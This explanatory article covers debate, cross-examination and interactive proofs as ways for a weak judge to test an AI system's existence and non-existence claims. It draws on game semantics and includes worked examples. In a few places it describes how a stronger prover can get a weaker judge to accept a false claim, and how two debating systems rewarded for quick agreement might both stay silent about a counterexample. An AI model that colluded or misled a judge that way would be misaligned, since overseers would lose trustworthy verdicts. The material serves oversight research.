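# Debate and cross-examination as tests of what AI systems say exists

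## Existence claims and the parts of a question-and-answer test

Debate and cross-examination test an AI system's claims when the person judging them cannot check everything behind them. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In a cross-examination, a questioner asks one system about its earlier statements to establish what it meant or expose a contradiction. Researchers study both mainly as approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of how a person or a weaker model can supervise a more capable AI system.

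Suppose an AI system has read an engineering firm's archive of 1,000 documents. An engineer asks whether any of them reports a failure of a component called part P, and the system answers either "one of them does" or "none does". She has time to read perhaps five documents.

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether any of the 1,000 documents in an archive contains a failure report. If the system says one does, she can ask which. It names document 412, and she can open it to see whether the report is there, without reading the other 999. If the system says none does, she has no particular document to check. She can open five and find nothing, but the report may still be in one of the remaining 995. Without some other argument, she could settle the question only by reading the whole archive, which she used the AI system to avoid.

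An *existence claim* is a claim that a stated domain contains at least one thing of a stated kind, such as "One of the 1,000 documents reports a failure of part P." A *non-existence claim*, such as "None of them does," is a claim that the domain contains nothing of that kind, so one exception refutes it. The *domain* is the collection of things the claim covers, here the 1,000 documents. A *witness* is a particular object that someone puts forward to show that an existence claim is true, here document 412.

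The domain needs to be specified more carefully than it usually is. If 60 of an archive's 1,000 documents are scans that the system's software turned into blank text, "none does" may be true of the 940 documents with readable text but false of the whole archive.

When the claims are false, the costs change places. Document 412 alone refutes "none does", while refuting "one does" takes the whole archive. The engineer need not go that far, since a system that cannot name a document has usually given her little reason to believe it. (Usually, because evidence for an existence claim can come without a witness: an old index might record one failure report for part P and omit the document number.)

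Karl Popper built his account of scientific testing on this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry gives the law of conservation of energy as an example, in the form "There is no perpetual motion machine". No number of observations verifies the law, but one working machine would falsify it. A statement that can falsify such a law has the form "There is an X at Y". A claim that comes with a witness has the same form, as in "There is a failure report in document 412". The archive is easier to check than the law in one respect, because it is finite and a patient reader could read all of it.

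### Why a judge needs a procedure

People now rely on work by AI systems that they could neither have produced nor read in full. The clearest recent case concerns a non-existence claim. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, amounts to the claim that a certain function has no "non-trivial" zero off one particular line in the complex plane. One zero off the line would refute it. Because the domain is infinite, mathematicians could not confirm the hypothesis by checking the zeros one at a time and needed a proof.

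On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers on it and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Five days later, colleagues of his used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the proof is still not easy to understand.

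People could accept this result without following it because a program can check a formal proof line by line. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still had to confirm that this statement was the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out.

Most claims have no such checker. Whether a document reports a failure of part P depends on someone reading it and deciding what counts as a failure. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract drafted by an AI system. A person has to judge whether each passage is correct, and reading the whole contract carefully to reach a single verdict would take too much effort. The judge has time for only a few well-chosen questions.

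### The parties and the last question

The *prover* makes a claim and answers questions about it. The *challenger* uses questions, counterexamples or counterarguments to try to show that the claim is false. The *judge*, called the verifier in the mathematical theory of interactive proofs, is the person or weaker model that gives the verdict. In the archive, the AI system that read the documents is the prover and the engineer is the judge. The challenger can be a second AI system that has read the same documents and has an incentive to expose the first one's false claims.

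However long the exchange runs, it has to end in a *leaf question*, which is one the judge can settle without further argument. "Does document 412 report a failure of part P?" is a leaf question for the engineer because she can open the document and look. "Does any document report a failure of part P?" could be one for a reader with a month to spare, but it isn't for her, so whether a question qualifies depends on the judge's resources as well as the wording.

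The judge of a leaf question must see the actual material, a condition that is easy to overlook. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) allows the debating systems to reveal small parts of material too large to show whole, but only where the revealed part cannot be a lie. In the paper's example, debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever uncovers the coin. So the engineer should open document 412 in the archive rather than rely on a passage the prover typed out for her.

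The judge must also be willing to end the argument. Document 412 might describe a seal that had "worn beyond tolerance", and the two sides could argue at length over whether that is a failure. Popper held that every test ends at some statement that people decide to accept. He compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and rests on evidence but can still be wrong.

In the mathematical models, the leaf questions are answered by an *oracle*, a black box that returns answers without showing how it reached them. For Chen and colleagues, the oracle represents human judgment or an external database such as the web. Unlike in everyday descriptions of these tests, the human answers in such a model are correct by definition, and the verifier is an algorithm that tries to use as few of them as possible. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*,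 instead make the verifier a human reader who chooses what to check and may check it badly. The engineer in the example is both verifier and oracle, since she decides which document to open and her reading of it settles the point.

### What it means for a test to work

The claim that none of the documents reports a failure of part P can be treated as a game. The challenger names one document and the judge opens it. The challenger wins if it reports such a failure; otherwise, the prover wins.

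A *winning strategy* is a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the other side does. If no document reports a failure, the prover has a winning strategy that takes no skill, because the challenger has no such document to name. If document 412 reports a failure, the challenger's winning strategy is to name it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* entry explains that the two sides cannot both have winning strategies, because if they played them against each other, both would have to win. Logicians have developed this idea into exact rules for "there is" and "for all".

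A challenger can have a winning strategy and fail to find it. If it has missed document 412, it may name document 77 and lose a game it could have won. The engineer sees only that document 77 is clean, and cannot tell whether the claim was true or the challenger missed an exception. A single win for the prover is therefore evidence for the claim only to the extent that the challenger would have found an exception if one existed. Much of the disagreement about debate is over how far one can rely on the challenger to do so.

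The challenger also needs a reason to disclose what it knows. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the engineer can rule for only one of the two systems, a challenger that knows about document 412 wins by naming it, and the prover has nothing to offer in return for the challenger's silence. If both systems are instead rewarded for agreeing quickly, the game is no longer zero-sum, and both might do best by not mentioning document 412.

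Irving and colleagues write the zero-sum condition into the rules of debate, where each system tries to maximize its probability of winning. In training, the verdict is also the reward the systems learn from. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore counts a set of debate rules as successful if the answering system answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

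Two further terms describe the test as a whole. *Completeness* means that a prover can successfully defend true claims. *Soundness* means that the judge accepts false claims with at most a small, stated probability, whatever the prover does. A useful test needs both, because an engineer could achieve completeness alone by believing every answer, or soundness alone by rejecting every answer.

The engineer accepts the existence claim if the prover names a document and that document reports a failure. A truthful prover that has found the report always passes this test, and a lying prover never does. The engineer has to open only one document.

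To test the claim "none does", suppose that she opens 100 different documents at random and accepts the claim if none of them reports a failure. A true claim always passes, so the test is complete. But if exactly one document reports a failure, she misses it and accepts the false claim with probability 90%. She would have to open 950 documents to reduce that probability to 5%. The same arithmetic applies to the example Zhang and colleagues use throughout their paper, a conference schedule that an AI system has drawn up and claims is free of conflicts. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule. If it has to meet *J* requirements and breaks only one, a randomly chosen check catches the fault with probability 1/*J*.

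All of this assumes that the judge reads correctly. An engineer who overlooks the failure report on page 30 of document 412 weakens soundness, and one who mistakes a routine inspection for a failure weakens completeness. The classical theory of interactive proofs does not account for such errors because its verifier is an algorithm that performs every check exactly.

### Who asks the questions

In the simplest arrangement, the judge questions one system. The engineer asks the prover which documents mention part P at all, what each concludes, and where, and she opens some of them to check its answers. Nobody else is looking for document 412, so whether it is found depends on which questions she asks. Most people who use an AI system already do an informal version of this. When the system argues for an answer it has been assigned, researchers call the arrangement *consultancy* and compare debate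 against it. Interactive proofs also have one prover, but the judge's questions follow a fixed procedure designed to make a lie likely to be detected.

In debate, an opposing system does the search. One system maintains that no document reports a failure, the other tries to show that one does, and the engineer opens only the document on which they end up disagreeing. She no longer has to know where to look, but she relies on the opponent being able and willing to look for her. Chen and colleagues object that this may be unrealistic, because debate assumes that the two systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful.

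In the third arrangement, one model questions another to look for contradictions. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which an "examiner" model receives a claim made by an "examinee" model. The examiner questions the examinee about the claim, asks follow-up questions based on the answers, and then decides whether the claim is correct, so it acts as both challenger and judge.

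In the archive example, the examiner might ask which parts the maintenance reports cover, and later what document 412 is about. If the examinee has said that no document describes part P breaking under load, and then describes document 412 as one that does, it has contradicted itself. The examiner has no reference text and never opens the archive, so it can test only whether the examinee's answers are consistent. A system that had missed document 412 could answer every question consistently and still be wrong.

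Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use *cross-examination* in a second sense, for a form of debate in which one side writes out every step of its work, the other identifies one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the archive, the prover would write 1,000 lines, one for each document, each stating that the document reports no failure of part P. The challenger would point to line 412, and the engineer would open document 412. She would do no more work than she did for the existence claim, because the challenger has supplied a witness against the prover.

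## The game of naming and challenging examples

In the archive, the game for "None of the documents reports a failure of part P" has one move, in which the challenger names a document and the judge opens it. The game takes longer for claims that combine "there is" with "every". "There is a server on which every backup succeeded" is an existence claim, but naming a server does not settle it, because somebody still has to check that server's backups.

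In the late 1950s the logician Leon Henkin described a game for sentences in which "for every" and "there is" alternate. He was interested in infinitely long sentences of this kind. Alfred Tarski's standard definition of truth removes one "for every" or "there is" at a time, so it would never reach the end of such a sentence. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka soon extended the game to "and", "or" and "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in an 1898 lecture explained the difference between "every" and "some" by who chooses the object.

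### The rules

The prover and the challenger start with a sentence and a fixed domain. At every point one of them defends the sentence in play and the other attacks it, and the prover begins as the defender. Sandu (2013), in *Games and Logic*, calls the two roles Verifier and Falsifier. ("Verifier" here means the side that defends the claim, whereas in interactive proofs it means the judge.)

| Sentence in play | Who moves | What happens next |
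|---|---|---|
| "There is an x such that ..." | Defender | Names an object, and play continues with the sentence about that object |
| "For every x, ..." | Attacker | Names an object, and play continues with the sentence about that object |
| "A or B" | Defender | Picks A or B, and play continues with it |
| "A and B" | Attacker | Picks A or B, and play continues with it |
| "Not A" | Nobody | The players swap roles and continue with A |
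| A simple sentence | Nobody | The game ends: the defender wins if the sentence is true, the attacker if it is false |

The rule for "and" follows from the rule for "for every". Someone who asserts "A and B" claims that both sentences hold, so the attacker may choose which one to test. "If A, then B" counts as "not A, or B".

Suppose that a company has three servers and backed up each of them on three days:

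| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | succeeded | failed | succeeded |
| Server 2 | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Server 3 | failed | succeeded | succeeded |

The prover claims that every backup succeeded on some server, and names server 2. The sentence in play is now "Every backup on server 2 succeeded", so the challenger names a day, say Tuesday. That leaves the simple sentence "Tuesday's backup on server 2 succeeded". The judge looks up only that entry, out of nine, and the prover wins.

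If the prover instead claims that no server had all its backups succeed, the negation swaps the roles. The challenger has to name a server whose backups supposedly all succeeded, and the prover has to answer with a day on which that server's backup failed. The challenger wins by naming server 2, which has no failed backups.

"Not every backup succeeded" and "There is a backup that did not succeed" should mean the same thing, and the rules treat them alike. In *Investigating the basic notions of Hintikka's Independence Friendly Logic*, Dechesne (2001) compares two such games. The same player chooses the object in both, and the games differ only in whether the players swap roles before or after the choice.

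Each step leaves a shorter sentence, so the game always ends, and it ends with a fact that the rules take as given. Sandu points out that these games presuppose the meanings of the basic words, so the judge cannot use them to decide whether a backup with three unreadable files "succeeded".

### Why one win is not enough

If the prover names server 1, the challenger names Tuesday and wins. The claim was still true, because the prover could have named server 2. Similarly, a false claim can survive a play if the challenger names the wrong day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) therefore defines a sentence as true if the player who starts as its defender has a winning strategy, and false if the opponent has one.

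In the table above, the prover has three strategies, one for each server it could name, and only naming server 2 is a winning strategy. A strategy for the challenger specifies a day for each of the three servers, so the challenger has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies, none of which wins if the prover names server 2.

If Wednesday's backup on server 2 had failed, each server would have exactly one failed backup and the claim would be false. The challenger's only winning strategy, out of 27, would be to pick Tuesday for server 1, Wednesday for server 2 and Monday for server 3. A challenger that picked days at random would find the failure only one time in three, so a judge who watched a single play would see the prover win with probability two thirds, even though the claim was false.

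One of the two sides always has a winning strategy, as Ernst Zermelo knew in 1913 for all finite games of this kind. The argument works backwards from the end. When one choice remains, the player who makes it either has a winning option or is certain to lose, so one side can already guarantee a win. The same reasoning then applies to positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the start. For sentences built with the rules above, the prover has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true by Tarski's definition.

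The argument holds only if each player can see the other's moves. On the changed table, a prover defending "For every day, there is a server whose backup succeeded that day" can always win if it hears the day first, since two of the three backups succeeded each day. If it must write down a server before it hears the day, neither side has a winning strategy, because no server succeeded on all three days and there was no day when all three failed. Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu built independence-friendly logic around games with such restrictions, and in that logic some sentences are neither true nor false.

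### Strategies written out as functions

A prover defending "For every day, there is a server whose backup succeeded that day" could write its whole strategy on a card: server 1 for Monday, server 2 for Tuesday, server 3 for Wednesday. Logicians call a rule of this kind a *Skolem function*. It gives a witness for each choice the challenger might make. In symbols, with R(x, y) for "y's backup succeeded on day x":

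- "For every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" is true if there is a function *f* such that R(*a*, *f*(*a*)) holds for every *a*.
- "There is a y such that, for every x, R(x, y)" is true if there is a single object *c* such that R(*a*, *c*) holds for every *a*.

On the changed table, the first sentence is true because eight of the prover's 27 possible functions win. The second is false because the prover needs one server that works on all three days, and there is none. A user who asks an AI system whether "some server was working each day" could mean either sentence, and the two require different evidence.

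Longer sentences need more functions. For "for every x there is a y such that for every z there is a w ...", the prover needs a function *f*(*x*) for its first choice and a function *g*(*x*, *z*) for its second. Some physical laws are Skolem functions. For any mass *m* and speed *v* there is a kinetic energy *e*, given by *e* = ½*mv*².

Instead of playing the game, a prover could hand the judge the whole card, which has one line for each day. If the card covered three days, the judge could check every line. If it covered a million, playing the game would leave the judge only one line to check, provided that the challenger picks a bad line if there is one. In debate between AI systems, the players also take turns before a judge too weak to check everything.

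### A witness from number theory

The search for elliptic curves of high *rank* shows how far a witness can support an existence claim. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are rational numbers, meaning numbers that can be written as fractions (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Mathematicians look for points on the curve whose coordinates are both rational. A line through two known points usually meets the curve at a third, so a few points can generate infinitely many others. The rank is the number of independent rational points on the curve, meaning points that generate infinite families and cannot be built from one another.

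The record rank rose from "at least 28" in 2006 to "at least 29" in 2024. Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, working with Claude, then found a curve of rank at least 30, which entered the database of records on August 20, 2026. A curve of rank at least 31 followed three days later, according to Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026).

The prompt, which Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reproduces, required Claude to support its claim with the coefficients of the curve and the x-coordinates of exactly 30 independent rational points on it. Anyone can put those numbers into the equation and check that the points lie on the curve. A finite calculation can also settle whether the points are independent, even though independence is a claim about infinitely many possible combinations. These checks don't depend on how the points were found, so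 nobody has to trust Claude's account of its search.

Proving that the second curve's rank is *exactly* 31 is harder, because it also requires showing that no 32nd independent point exists. A list of 31 points cannot show that. Spider's Web reports that the discoverers' argument for the exact value relied on two unproved assumptions, one of them the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians also do not know whether ranks are bounded, that is, whether there is a number that no curve's rank exceeds. In the game, the prover names a number and the challenger has to answer with a curve of higher rank. A prover that had named 28 would have lost in 2024, and one that had named 30 would have lost on August 23, 2026. Each new curve rules out only the numbers below its rank. To show that ranks are unbounded, mathematicians would need an argument that supplies a curve of higher rank for every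 number, which amounts to a Skolem function for the challenger.

### Existence as something one can find

Hintikka thought that the game showed what "there is" means, as well as giving the right truth values. He took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, which Wittgenstein called language-games. Hintikka held that the activities for "there is" and "every" are seeking and finding. Hintikka (2014), *Language-Games as a Focal Notion in Language Theory*, gives the example of how mathematicians define continuity, using "one can find" in place of "there is": given any margin of error, however small, one can find a distance within which the function stays inside that margin.

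The philosopher Erik Stenius once asked Hintikka how seeking and finding could help constitute our notion of existence. Hintikka answered with a question about Stenius's native Swedish, in which the ordinary way to say that something exists is *det finns*, literally "one can find". He added that other languages have similar expressions.

The answer shows that speakers connect existence with finding, but not that existence consists in being findable. If a failure report sits in an archive whose only key is lost, most people would say that the report exists although nobody can find it. Hintikka's view can account for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his logic, someone who asserts a sentence with "there is" makes a claim about what can happen in the game when the player searches free of practical constraints. With no lost keys and unlimited time, the player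 would find the report. But any search that an engineer or an AI system can carry out falls far short of this, so a failed search is correspondingly weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

### Dialogues that never consult the table

Paul Lorenzen began developing a different kind of logical game at about the same time as Henkin, and Kuno Lorenz later worked on it with him. In their dialogues, a proponent makes a claim, an opponent attacks it, and the two take turns attacking and defending without checking any claim against outside facts. Saarinen's *Dialogue Semantics Versus Game-Theoretical Semantics* (1981) lists three ways the rules treat the sides differently. The proponent may assert a simple sentence only after the opponent has asserted it. Only the proponent may repeat an attack or a defense. The proponent wins only if the opponent has no move left after finitely many steps.

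Take the claim "Monday's backup on server 3 succeeded, or it did not." In Hintikka's game, the prover checks the table, sees that the backup failed and picks "it did not". In a dialogue it goes like this:

1. The opponent attacks the claim by asking which half the proponent will defend.
2. The proponent cannot choose "it succeeded", because that is a simple sentence and the opponent has not asserted it. It chooses "it did not succeed".
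3. The opponent attacks this by asserting that the backup did succeed.
4. The proponent goes back to the question in step 1 and gives the other answer, "it succeeded", which the opponent has just asserted. The opponent has no move left.

The proponent wins regardless of what happened on Monday. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* defines a claim as *valid* if the proponent has a winning strategy for it. A valid claim is true because of its form, whatever the facts are. "There is a server on which every backup succeeded" is true of the original table, but the proponent has no winning strategy for it in a dialogue, since a different table would make it false.

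Hintikka dismissed the dialogues as parlor games because the players never deal with anything outside language. Saarinen agrees that they lack this contact with the world. He writes that to verify that there is a linebacker at the University of California, Los Angeles, who weighs more than 250 pounds, one has to produce a person and check him. He did not mean this as a criticism, though. A definition of validity that never mentions objects also avoids infinite collections of them, which some logicians count as an advantage. Later versions of the dialogues also added rules for facts.

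Cross-examination that tests only whether an AI system's answers are consistent is close to a dialogue in Lorenzen's sense, because nobody looks for the things the system says exist.

### Who plays, and why

Wilfrid Hodges, who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic and games, raised an objection he called the "Dawkins question", after a remark by the biologist Richard Dawkins about finding the right actor for a metaphor of purpose. Hodges argued that if the players' wish to win is supposed to explain something, there should be a believable story in which someone is trying to do something intelligible and doing it is the same as winning the game.

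Hintikka offered such a story, in which the prover is "Myself" and the challenger is a hostile Nature. I can never rely on Nature to present the object I want, so I need a strategy that works whatever Nature does. According to the entry, this is unconvincing because Nature's motives make no difference to the game and nothing in the game corresponds to seeking. The prover names server 2, and the rules don't cover how it came to know about that server. The entry suggests thinking of a winning strategy as a kind of proof instead.

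The dialogues face the same question. Lorenzen described the opponent's moves as attacks, although many of them look more like help. When an examiner picks one half of "A and B" for the student to prove, the student's task becomes easier to follow. Genot and Jacot (2012), in *Semantic Games for Algorithmic Players*, give a partial reply for a related game about what follows from what. Their players have limited computing power and prefer shorter play when the result would be the same. From assumptions like these, Genot and Jacot derive a rule much like Lorenzen and Lorenz's restriction, which gives the restriction a reason within the game. The rule is that the side defending the conclusion does best never to assert a simple sentence that the other side has not asserted first.

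It is easier to explain why the players would try to win when they are actual AI systems, because developers can train them to do so. But this training doesn't guarantee that they will find their winning strategies.

Dechesne raises a separate doubt about whether the game is needed. She argues that the semantics of independence-friendly logic seems to rest on Skolem functions rather than on the game. Her evidence includes an example from Hodges in which the rules forbid the prover to use the challenger's first choice when making its last move, but give the prover a spare move in between. The prover can copy the challenger's choice into the spare move and then consult the copy. This is a good strategy in a game, but Hintikka excluded it by adding that moves for "there is" never depend on earlier moves for "there is". That rule is strange for a game but expected if "strategy" meant a list of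 Skolem functions all along.

Another reason Sandu prefers the games is that they show how to turn a strategy for defending one sentence into a strategy for defending an equivalent one. Suppose the prover can defend "A or (B and C)". It can then also defend "(A or B) and (A or C)". If it defended the first sentence by picking A, it picks A again, whichever half of the second sentence the challenger chooses. If it picked "B and C", it now picks B in the first half and C in the second.

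Dechesne's doubt looks justified as a matter of definition. Henkin used the game only as a metaphor and stated the condition for truth in terms of functions. If the domain is infinite, the prover may have a good reply to each possible challenge, but it takes the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, to guarantee a single function that gives a reply to every challenge. The game matters more for testing a claim. A function can exist without anyone being able to use it, and Dechesne asks whether a strategy would have to be constructive, so that a player could actually follow it. A judge usually has no function to inspect and sees only the moves of a single play.

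*The games of logic and the games of inquiry* (Hintikka, 1998) distinguishes semantic games, which define what it is for a sentence to be true, from games of inquiry, in which people try to find out which sentences are true. Hintikka writes that treating them as the same is a form of Meno's paradox, the puzzle of how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. People who set out to learn whether some server has a perfect record must already understand what would make that claim true, and the semantic game is meant to supply that understanding. But this leaves open how the results of an inquiry could provide a winning strategy in the semantic game.

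### Taking back a choice

One way to connect the two kinds of game is to let the prover change its answers, as the proponent did in step 4 of the dialogue about server 3 when it returned to an earlier question. *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (Coquand, 2026) describes semantic games that allow this. In these games, only the prover may take back a move. It can withdraw an object it has named and name another, using what it has learned from the challenger's replies.

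This helps with existence claims that are certainly true but whose witness the prover cannot name in advance. A well-known example is "There is someone in the bar such that, if they drink, everyone in the bar drinks." This is true of any bar with at least one person in it, though it sounds absurd. If everyone drinks, anyone can be the witness. If someone does not drink, that person can be the witness, because an "if" sentence counts as true when its first part is false.

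A prover that does not know who drinks can still win. Suppose it names Ann, claiming that if Ann drinks, everyone does. The challenger can refute this only if Ann drinks and someone else does not, so it names a non-drinker, Bob. The prover then withdraws Ann and names Bob. "If Bob drinks, everyone drinks" is true because Bob does not drink, as the challenger has just shown. The prover never needs to withdraw more than once, because the challenger's counterexample is the new witness.

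Coquand's example is the claim that a function *f*, whose values are whole numbers from zero upwards, has a smallest value. The prover cannot examine every value if there are infinitely many, so it starts by claiming that *f*(0) is the smallest. If the challenger replies with an input that has a lower value, the prover withdraws 0 and names that input instead. Each withdrawal lowers the value, which can only happen finitely many times before it reaches zero, so the prover eventually wins.

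The prover can win without finding the smallest value. Suppose the function begins 10, 8, 3, 27, 0 and the challenger always tries the next position. The prover moves from 10 to 8 and from 8 to 3. The challenger then offers 27, which is not lower than 3, and loses. The claim that there is a smallest value is true, but the prover's last candidate, 3, is wrong and would mislead a judge who wanted to know that value.

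To close the gap in Hintikka's account, Bonnay (2004), in *Preuves et jeux sémantiques*, adapts a result of Coquand's to Hintikka's games and lets the prover take back moves. Each rule of proof in elementary logic then comes with an algorithm that turns winning strategies for the rule's premises into a winning strategy for its conclusion. Someone who has found a proof by inquiry can therefore extract from it a way to win the semantic game. This is a good reply for claims that people can prove, but it does not help with a claim such as "Server 2 has a perfect record", which depends on the table and cannot be proved by logic alone.

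Allowing withdrawals makes a false claim more likely to survive when the challenger is fallible. In the changed table, every server has one failed backup. If the challenger picks days at random, a prover that may name only one server gets its false claim past the challenger with probability 2/3. A prover that may withdraw and try all three servers fails only if the challenger finds the failed backup three times in a row, so it succeeds with probability 26/27. A perfect challenger would still defeat it every time.

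The last example in Coquand's paper, from work by Sergei Soloviev, shows that a challenger can lose in this way without making random guesses. The prover claims that there is a number *x* for which *f*(*x*) is at least as large as every number. This is false for any function *f*, since *f*(*x*) + 1 is always larger. In the example, *f* is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function computed by a primitive recursive program. These programs form a large class, but a challenger that can run only them cannot calculate *f*(*x*) + 1 in general. The prover names 0, 1, 2 and so on, withdrawing each number when the challenger beats it. Because the function grows faster than the challenger's answers can, one of those answers is eventually no larger than *f*(*x*), and the prover wins. Coquand concludes that when the players are unequal, for instance in computing resources, the stronger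 one can lead the other to believe a false statement.

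## How random questions to one prover can test a claim that nothing exists

In Coquand's example, a prover with more computing power exhausts a weaker challenger and gets a false statement accepted. An *interactive proof* protects a weak judge, called the verifier, against this. The verifier questions a single prover of unlimited power and chooses some of the questions at random, so the prover cannot prepare for them. A few dozen such questions are enough to test some non-existence claims, even when the domain is far too large to search and no second system is looking for exceptions.

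Claims that something exists can often be checked without random questions. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 map units long, and anyone with the data could check the length by adding up the distances. Showing that no shorter round trip existed took researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every true "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

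Neural networks can learn to exchange short proofs of this sort. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a prover and a verifier on images that might contain a blue plus sign. The prover always argued that the plus was there. It learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. A prover arguing that an image contained no plus would have had no coordinates to send.

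Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. The verifier is an algorithm that can toss coins and runs in *polynomial time*, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It exchanges messages with a prover for a number of rounds, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with probability 1 (completeness), and accepts a false claim with probability at most some small number δ, whatever strategy the prover uses (soundness). Both probabilities are over the verifier's coin tosses, so they don't depend on how often provers lie.

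### Two graphs and a secret coin

A *graph* is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. "These graphs are not isomorphic" is therefore a non-existence claim, and its domain is the set of all relabellings. A graph with four points has 24 relabellings, and one with 30 points has about 2.7 × 10³².

If the graphs are isomorphic, a prover can show it by naming one relabelling that works. If the prover claims that they are not, the verifier can test the claim as follows:

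1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose graph A or graph B.
2. It relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the result came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, it starts again with a new coin toss and a new relabelling, and it accepts after 20 right answers.

Suppose that graph A is a path, 1–2–3–4, and graph B is a star, with point 1 joined to each of the other three. The claim that no relabelling turns A into B is true, because the star has a point with three lines and the path has none, and relabelling does not change that. The prover can always tell which graph was relabelled by looking for a point with three lines.

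Now suppose that graph B is the path 2–4–1–3. The claim is false, since both graphs are paths through four points. The 24 relabellings of a path give only 12 different results, because a path is the same read from either end. Each result comes from exactly two relabellings of graph A and two of graph B. Whichever result the prover receives, the two graphs are equally likely to be its source, so any answer is right with probability 1/2, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The prover answers all 20 rounds correctly with probability 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

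The verifier's evidence that no relabelling turns A into B is that the prover keeps answering correctly, which it could do only by luck if such a relabelling existed. The verifier doesn't have to try any relabellings itself. A wrong answer, however, doesn't show that the claim is false, because the graphs may differ and the prover may have failed to tell them apart. The theory rules out this possibility by assuming that the honest prover has unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

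The test also works only if the coin toss is secret, since a prover that saw it could answer correctly about any pair of graphs. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that anything provable with secret coins is also provable by some other protocol in which the prover sees every toss.

### Counting the exceptions

The coin trick works because relabelling hides which graph the verifier started from. The *sum-check protocol*, which grew out of work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, covers a much wider range of claims. It restates "no assignment satisfies this formula" as "the number of satisfying assignments is zero" and tests that number.

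In the formula "x and y", each variable is either 0 (false) or 1 (true). The prover says that no assignment satisfies the formula, but exactly one does: x = 1, y = 1. This example is easy to check by eye, but the protocol follows the same steps for formulas that nobody could check that way.

The two sides first turn the formula into a polynomial with the same values. "x and y" becomes *xy*. (In longer formulas, "not x" becomes 1 − *x*, and "x or y" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*.) Adding up *xy* over the four assignments gives 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, but the prover claims a total of 0. The two sides do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The modulus is prime, which the argument needs, and it is larger than any possible count, so a true count above zero cannot turn into 0.

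In round 1, the verifier asks for the sum of *xy* over both values of *y*, with *x* left open. The true answer is *x*·0 + *x*·1 = *x*. The verifier will check that the polynomial's values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to the claimed total. For the true answer they add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends the constant polynomial 0, which passes the check. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and sets *x* = 37. The polynomial has a value there even though 37 is not a truth value. The prover is now committed to the claim that 37·0 + 37·1 is 0, when it is 37.

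In round 2, the verifier asks for the polynomial in *y* when *x* = 37. The true answer is 37*y*, whose values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 add up to 37. The prover needs them to add up to 0, so it has to lie again and sends the constant 0. The verifier then picks another random number for *y*, say 64.

In the last check, the verifier computes *xy* itself. The product 37 × 64 is 2,368, which leaves a remainder of 45 when divided by 101. The prover's polynomial gives 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

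The prover could have been lucky. In each round the true polynomial is a straight line, and the verifier rejects anything more complicated. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values. In round 1, the lines 0 and *x* agree only at *x* = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0, which had a 1/101 chance, the prover's claim about the rest of the sum would have become true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. Round 2 gives the prover another 1/101 chance, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%, whatever lie the prover tells.

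The protocol works because a single exception changes the polynomial almost everywhere. Only one of the four assignments satisfies "x and y", but *xy* differs from 0 at 10,000 of the 10,201 pairs of numbers modulo 101. So a verifier that picks a random pair is very likely to expose a false claim that no assignment satisfies the formula.

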